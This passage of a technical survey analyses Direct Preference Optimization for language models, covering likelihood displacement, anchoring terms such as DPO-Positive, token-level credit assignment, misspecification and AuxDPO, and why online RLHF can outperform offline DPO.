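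Two methods from 2024 added anchors to DPO. In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which penalizes the policy when it makes the preferred response less likely than the reference model does. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, adds the supervised loss on the preferred response, divided by the response's length. Its developers knew the older problem well. Kyunghyun Cho and Jason Weston had worked on unlikelihood training, and Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He had published a 2021 paper on off-policy text generation that Le Roux and colleagues cite as early evidence of instability.

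| Method | Term that protects good examples | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training (2019) | $-\log p(x_t)$ | Always |
| TD3+BC (2021) | $(\pi(s)-a)^2$ | Always |
| SLiC-HF (2023) | $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}})$ | Always |
| Contrastive Preference Learning (2023) | $\lambda\log\pi(a^-)$ in place of $\log\pi(a^-)$ | Always |
| DPO-Positive (2024) | $\lambda\max\big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\big)$, taken off the log-ratio gap | Once $y_w$ has fallen below the reference |
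| Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (2024) | $-\frac{\alpha}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | Always |

For a single pair, the last three do much the same thing. Each changes the update from $g_w - g_l$ to $u\,g_w - v\,g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The ratio $u/v$ determines the update's direction, so apart from the step size, only that ratio matters. In the earlier example, where $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, the preferred response gains probability only if $u/v$ exceeds 1.6. The ratio is 1 in DPO, and weighting the rejected response by 0.6 raises the ratio to 1.67. DPO-Positive raises the ratio to $1+\lambda$, but only after the preferred response's probability has started to fall.

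The supervised term works differently, because its strength is constant while DPO's push shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a preferred response of 200 tokens, the ratio is only 1.1 at the start and passes 1.6 when the margin reaches 2.4. If the gradients kept the same lengths and angle, the preferred response would first lose probability and then recover. The supervised term is weaker for longer responses, so the same $\alpha$ can protect short responses but not long ones.

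An anchor such as a supervised term counteracts the fall in likelihood but doesn't remove its cause. This may be why selecting preference pairs with dissimilar responses worked better than adding a supervised term in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments.

### How close the earlier work came

The unlimited downward push and the supervised anchor were both known before DPO. The DPO paper identified the push as the likely reason its baseline failed. But neither explains likelihood displacement. Unmodified REINFORCE can gain from pushing down a bad response even when no good response is involved. Displacement within a pair also requires shared parameters, which carry part of the downward push over to the preferred response.

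The closest precedent is a much older algorithm that Welleck and colleagues list among the relatives of their method. In Michael Collins's structured perceptron (2002), each output has a vector of features $\phi$ and a score that is a weighted sum of them. When the model ranks a wrong output above the correct one, training adds $\phi_{\text{correct}} - \phi_{\text{wrong}}$ to the weights. The score of the correct output then changes by

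$$\|\phi_{\text{correct}}\|^2 - \phi_{\text{correct}}\cdot\phi_{\text{wrong}}$$

which has the same form as the condition for displacement, with features in place of gradients. With features (1, 0) for the correct output and (2, 1) for the wrong one, the correct output's score falls by 1 while the wrong one's falls by 3.

In a perceptron this does no harm, because the program outputs the highest-ranked candidate and the ranking has improved. A language model samples from its probabilities, so it matters where the lost probability goes. The arithmetic was available two decades before DPO, but no earlier account has turned up that applies it to a model's probabilities or connects it to shared tokens and hidden representations, so that part of the failure counts as new.

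## Where does the comparison with offline RL fail?

DPO avoids several problems of offline reinforcement learning. It never trains a value estimate on its own estimates, the state after each token is known exactly, and sampling new responses takes little compute. But DPO uses the same network to represent the policy and the reward, so any limit on the policies it can express also limits the rewards it can learn.

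### No estimates built on estimates

Q-learning computes its estimates partly from other estimates, which is called bootstrapping, so errors in the estimates for later situations pass to earlier ones. Suppose taking the maximum over noisy estimates adds 0.1 to every target in a task with no fixed end. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the error $e$ settles where $e = 0.1 + 0.99e$, so the estimates end up 10 too high.

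Engineers slow this feedback by computing the targets with an older copy of the network. *Q-SFT* (2024), which adapts Q-learning to language models, describes the usual method, in which the copy is slowly updated to follow the network being trained. DPO also keeps a copy, the reference model, but uses it only to measure how far the policy has moved. DPO's targets are human labels, which don't change during training. A wrong label distorts the margin on its own pair and, through shared parameters, may distort the margins on similar pairs, but a distorted margin never becomes the target for another pair.

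Feedback can still arise in another way if DPO runs in rounds and the policy writes the responses for the next round, because its errors then affect its future training data. Chen and colleagues' oscillating policies came from this kind of feedback loop, which offline DPO doesn't have.

### Known transitions and cheap samples

The result of a robot's movement is uncertain, so a method like COMBO has to learn a model of the environment, which adds its own errors. Text generation doesn't need a learned model of this kind, because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes these transitions as deterministic, known and tree-shaped.

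The tree shape also weakens the analogy with DAgger. A driver who drifts toward the kerb can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model can't return to an earlier text unless it can delete tokens. It can only write a correction after the mistake. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that the standard argument for online imitation, that the learner discovers how to recover from its mistakes, carries over directly.

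Transitions are known only within a single response. Once a user replies or a program returns a result, the model faces an uncertain environment again. *Q-SFT*, which is meant for such multi-turn tasks, brings back bootstrapped value estimates.

DPO's data is "offline" mainly because its labels are fixed. A language model needs only computing time to generate new responses, while a robot may have to risk damage to try a new action. But human judgments of the new responses are still expensive, and a reward model fitted to the original comparisons can't replace them. Swamy and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality: processing a dataset can't add information about its source.

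### DPO token by token

The original derivation treats a whole response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss with each token as an action. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text after adding it. If $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward obtainable from $s$ onward, after the KL penalty, then the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

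Summing this over a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so its value cancels too, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

The implicit reward of a single token therefore measures how much that token improves the prospects for the whole response. Suppose that responses have two tokens, first A or B and then x or y, and that only Ax earns a reward, which is 2 and comes at the end. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the value is 0.95 at the prompt, 1.43 after A and 0 after B.

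| Token | Reward | Change in value | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.48 | 0.48 |
| x after A | 2 | −1.43 | 0.57 |
| y after A | 0 | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| B | 0 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| x or y after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A produces no reward itself but gets credit for making the reward possible, and B gets all the blame for ruling it out. This is credit assignment, a central problem of reinforcement learning that doesn't arise when the whole response is one action.

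The token-level reading of DPO brings back values and credit assignment, but not bootstrapping. Q-learning has to train its value estimates until they are consistent from one situation to the next. A language model's token scores, read as value estimates, are already consistent, because any set of them is optimal for some reward, as Rafailov and colleagues show. DPO only has to find scores whose reward fits the labels. Their step from values back to rewards comes from *IQ-Learn*, so this reading of DPO is inherited from imitation learning.

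Labels on whole responses may not determine how much credit each token gets. If people have compared only the responses Ax and By, raising the odds of A over B by a factor of $e^2$ fits a reward gap of 2. Leaving A and B equally likely, but giving x a probability of 0.88 after A and y a probability of 0.12 after B, fits it too. Which tokens get the credit then depends on other comparisons and on how the network generalizes.

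The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited to a few qualitative examples from Rafailov and colleagues. In one, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position. The DPO model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere.

They also tested beam search, which extends several promising partial responses at each step. They derived that searching for the most probable response under a DPO policy amounts to searching for a high reward. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and the win rate fell. Unlike DPO training, beam search looks for responses with a high implicit reward, so it can favor responses whose reward is overestimated, as Q-learning does with actions during training.

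### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some policies and therefore only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO finds when the true reward is not among them.

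Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times people have compared responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ the true probability that $i$ wins, and $p^\theta_{ij}$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With plenty of labels for each pair, DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,p^\theta_{ij}\big)$$

If some policy predicts every $p_{ij}$ correctly, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to get some pairs wrong, and which ones depends on the counts.

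Their smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, and one parameter, $\theta$. The responses have scores $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so B is best.

Suppose people mostly compare A with C. A is better by 1, and the implicit rewards of A and C differ by $\beta\theta$, so DPO raises $\theta$ toward $1/\beta$. But raising $\theta$ also lowers B's score. The table gives the resulting policies for $\beta = 1$.

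| Training | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 80% A against C, 10% each other pair | 44% | 24% | 32% | 0.91 |
| DPO, almost all A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the third and fourth rows, DPO reverses the order of A and B and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins when about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C. These policies minimize the loss exactly, so neither more labels in the same proportions nor better optimization would help. RLHF with an accurate reward can't do worse than the reference model in expected reward.

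Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage isn't sufficient for DPO, since DPO can fail even when the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. But they measure coverage by the reference model, and the data in the bad cases can't have come from that model. Independent samples from it would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then move in the right direction. With the 80% mixture, B makes up only a tenth of the compared responses, so the data covers it less well. The failure still differs from the earlier coverage problem because B does appear in the data, and unlimited labels would remove the error if the policy had a separate score for each response.

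A separate reward model helps only if it is more flexible than the policy. If its rewards also had to take the form $(u, -u, 0)$, it would fit the same wrong value to the same data, and RLHF would produce the same policies as DPO.

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues add an auxiliary number to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers may vary only in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, this means that A and B must receive the same number. The true rewards then split exactly:

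$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$$

In AuxDPO, the policy supplies the first part and the auxiliary numbers supply the second. Every comparison now fits, so the counts no longer matter and the policy moves toward B. AuxDPO provably approaches the RLHF policy when $\beta$ is large enough. At $\beta = 1$ in this example, it gives B a probability of only 51%, while RLHF gives it 66%. Language-model training often uses a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary runs.

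In the AuxDPO experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gain doesn't establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy. A model this large can probably match almost any set of rewards on its training pairs, in which case the conflict in the three-response example wouldn't arise on the training data. Varying only how often each pair appears would test the explanation more directly.

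### The same problem in older statistics

The dependence on counts is a general property of maximum likelihood with a wrong model. Halbert White proved in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, the estimate converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth in KL divergence. Which member is closest depends on where the data lie. For example, the best straight line through the curve $y = x^2$ has a slope of 1 if the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of −1 if they lie evenly between −1 and 0.

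Gopalan and colleagues cite White's paper for this problem. Their formula for DPO applies White's result to the Bradley-Terry model, with the implicit reward in place of an ordinary parameter. The sensitivity to counts therefore comes from statistics rather than offline reinforcement learning. Gopalan and colleagues add that the policy can become worse than the reference model, because the fitted reward and the policy are the same object.

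Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can also have a wrong model. For the commuter who always took the 20-minute route, for example, no weight on travel time can make that middle route the best one. There, a researcher can add features to the reward without changing the policy's architecture, whereas in DPO a more flexible reward requires a more flexible policy.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, also blame the link between reward and policy. They consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove that, under mild conditions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. This is because these losses measure change from the reference model, and almost any preference data reward some change.

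Suppose people prefer one response to another 60% of the time and the reference model already produces the two in that proportion. DPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.5, which raises its share to 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, its share rises to 99%. This is harmful if the ideal policy matches the proportions of human preferences, as Hu and colleagues suggest. But RLHF with an accurate reward makes the same change, because its objective is to increase reward subject to a KL penalty. The result is better read as an argument against that objective than as a failure caused by DPO's implicit reward.

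### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only under an assumption that often fails. They start from the optimal policy for a reward gap $\Delta r$ between the two responses in a pair:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

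The assumption is that the left side is positive for every pair, which means the RLHF policy makes the preferred response the more likely one. This assumption can fail. If the reference model makes $y_w$ a thousand times less likely than $y_l$, the first term on the right is −6.9. With $\Delta r = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term adds only 5, so the best policy still makes $y_w$ about seven times less likely than $y_l$.

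Yang and colleagues claim that the two methods then optimize different objectives, with RLHF stopping at −1.9 while DPO keeps pushing the log odds upward without limit. DPO does this only if $y_w$ wins every recorded comparison. A reward gap of 0.5 means that $y_w$ should win 62% of the time, and with enough labels in that proportion, the DPO loss also has its minimum at −1.9. If $y_w$ does win every time, DPO's log odds diverge even when the assumption holds. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra of DPO's derivation works whether or not the assumption holds. The divergence therefore comes from one-sided labels, which Ford's 1957 condition already covers, and not from a poor reference model.

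Their measurements do show how often the reference model gives the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs violated the assumption. The reference model's log odds had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. With this $\beta$, that average corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, or a win rate of 50.5%, so the reward scores probably weren't on the Bradley-Terry scale. Differences in length also affect the log odds, as they affected Chen and colleagues' ranking accuracies, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours bad answers.

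The argument is right only that DPO guarantees an improvement over the reference model rather than a correct ranking. Chen and colleagues had already shown this in 2024, and RLHF doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either.

Yang and colleagues propose adding an extra margin for pairs to which the reference model gives low probability. To test this, they damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO then reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while their method reached 27.6%. This is good evidence that a poor reference model harms DPO. They didn't run RLHF from the same damaged model, so we can't tell from this test whether it would harm RLHF less.

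### Why a separate reward model can learn more from the same data

Swamy and colleagues begin by proving the opposite, that DPO and RLHF give the same policy, regardless of coverage or the number of comparisons, if three conditions hold. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same rewards, the policy class must contain the best policy, and optimization must be exact. Gopalan's three-response example violates the first two conditions because the policy cannot express the true reward.

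Yet in practice online training does better even when the reward model and the policy are almost identical networks. In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, starting both networks from the same checkpoint and training them on the same comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, although both used the same optimizer and hyperparameters.

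They then compared three ways of scoring responses with the same network. An ordinary reward model, which gives the finished response one score, was the most accurate on held-out comparisons. A network whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, was the least accurate. Using one network as both policy and reward therefore makes the reward less accurate even on familiar data.

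Their explanation is that judging a finished summary is easier than writing one. In the two-token example, the reward only has to capture that Ax is worth 2. The policy must also set the probability of A as the first token, which depends on everything that could follow. DPO has to learn these probabilities directly from the comparisons. RLHF learns the simpler reward first and then computes a policy from it, so it searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward.

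This predicts that online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging, and two experiments agreed:

- For two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to plan, online training added about one percentage point at most.
- With ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person, it added nothing. A judge would have to know the human summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out.

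Poor reward scores could also explain the result of the second experiment, because the reward model had no access to the human summaries for new posts. The two-word task is stronger evidence, although it may have left less room for improvement.

Swamy and colleagues take their central idea from inverse reinforcement learning. They cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 for learning an expert's reward instead of copying the expert's actions, because the reward is often simpler. But that argument relied on a small set of candidate rewards. Swamy and colleagues extend it to reward models as large as the policy by assuming that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions.

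Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy everywhere. The misspecification in Gopalan's explanation would remain, because no amount of data lets a policy express a reward outside its range. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the summarization data, the gap stayed roughly constant, which doesn't favour either explanation. Distinguishing the two would take far more comparisons than the full dataset contains.
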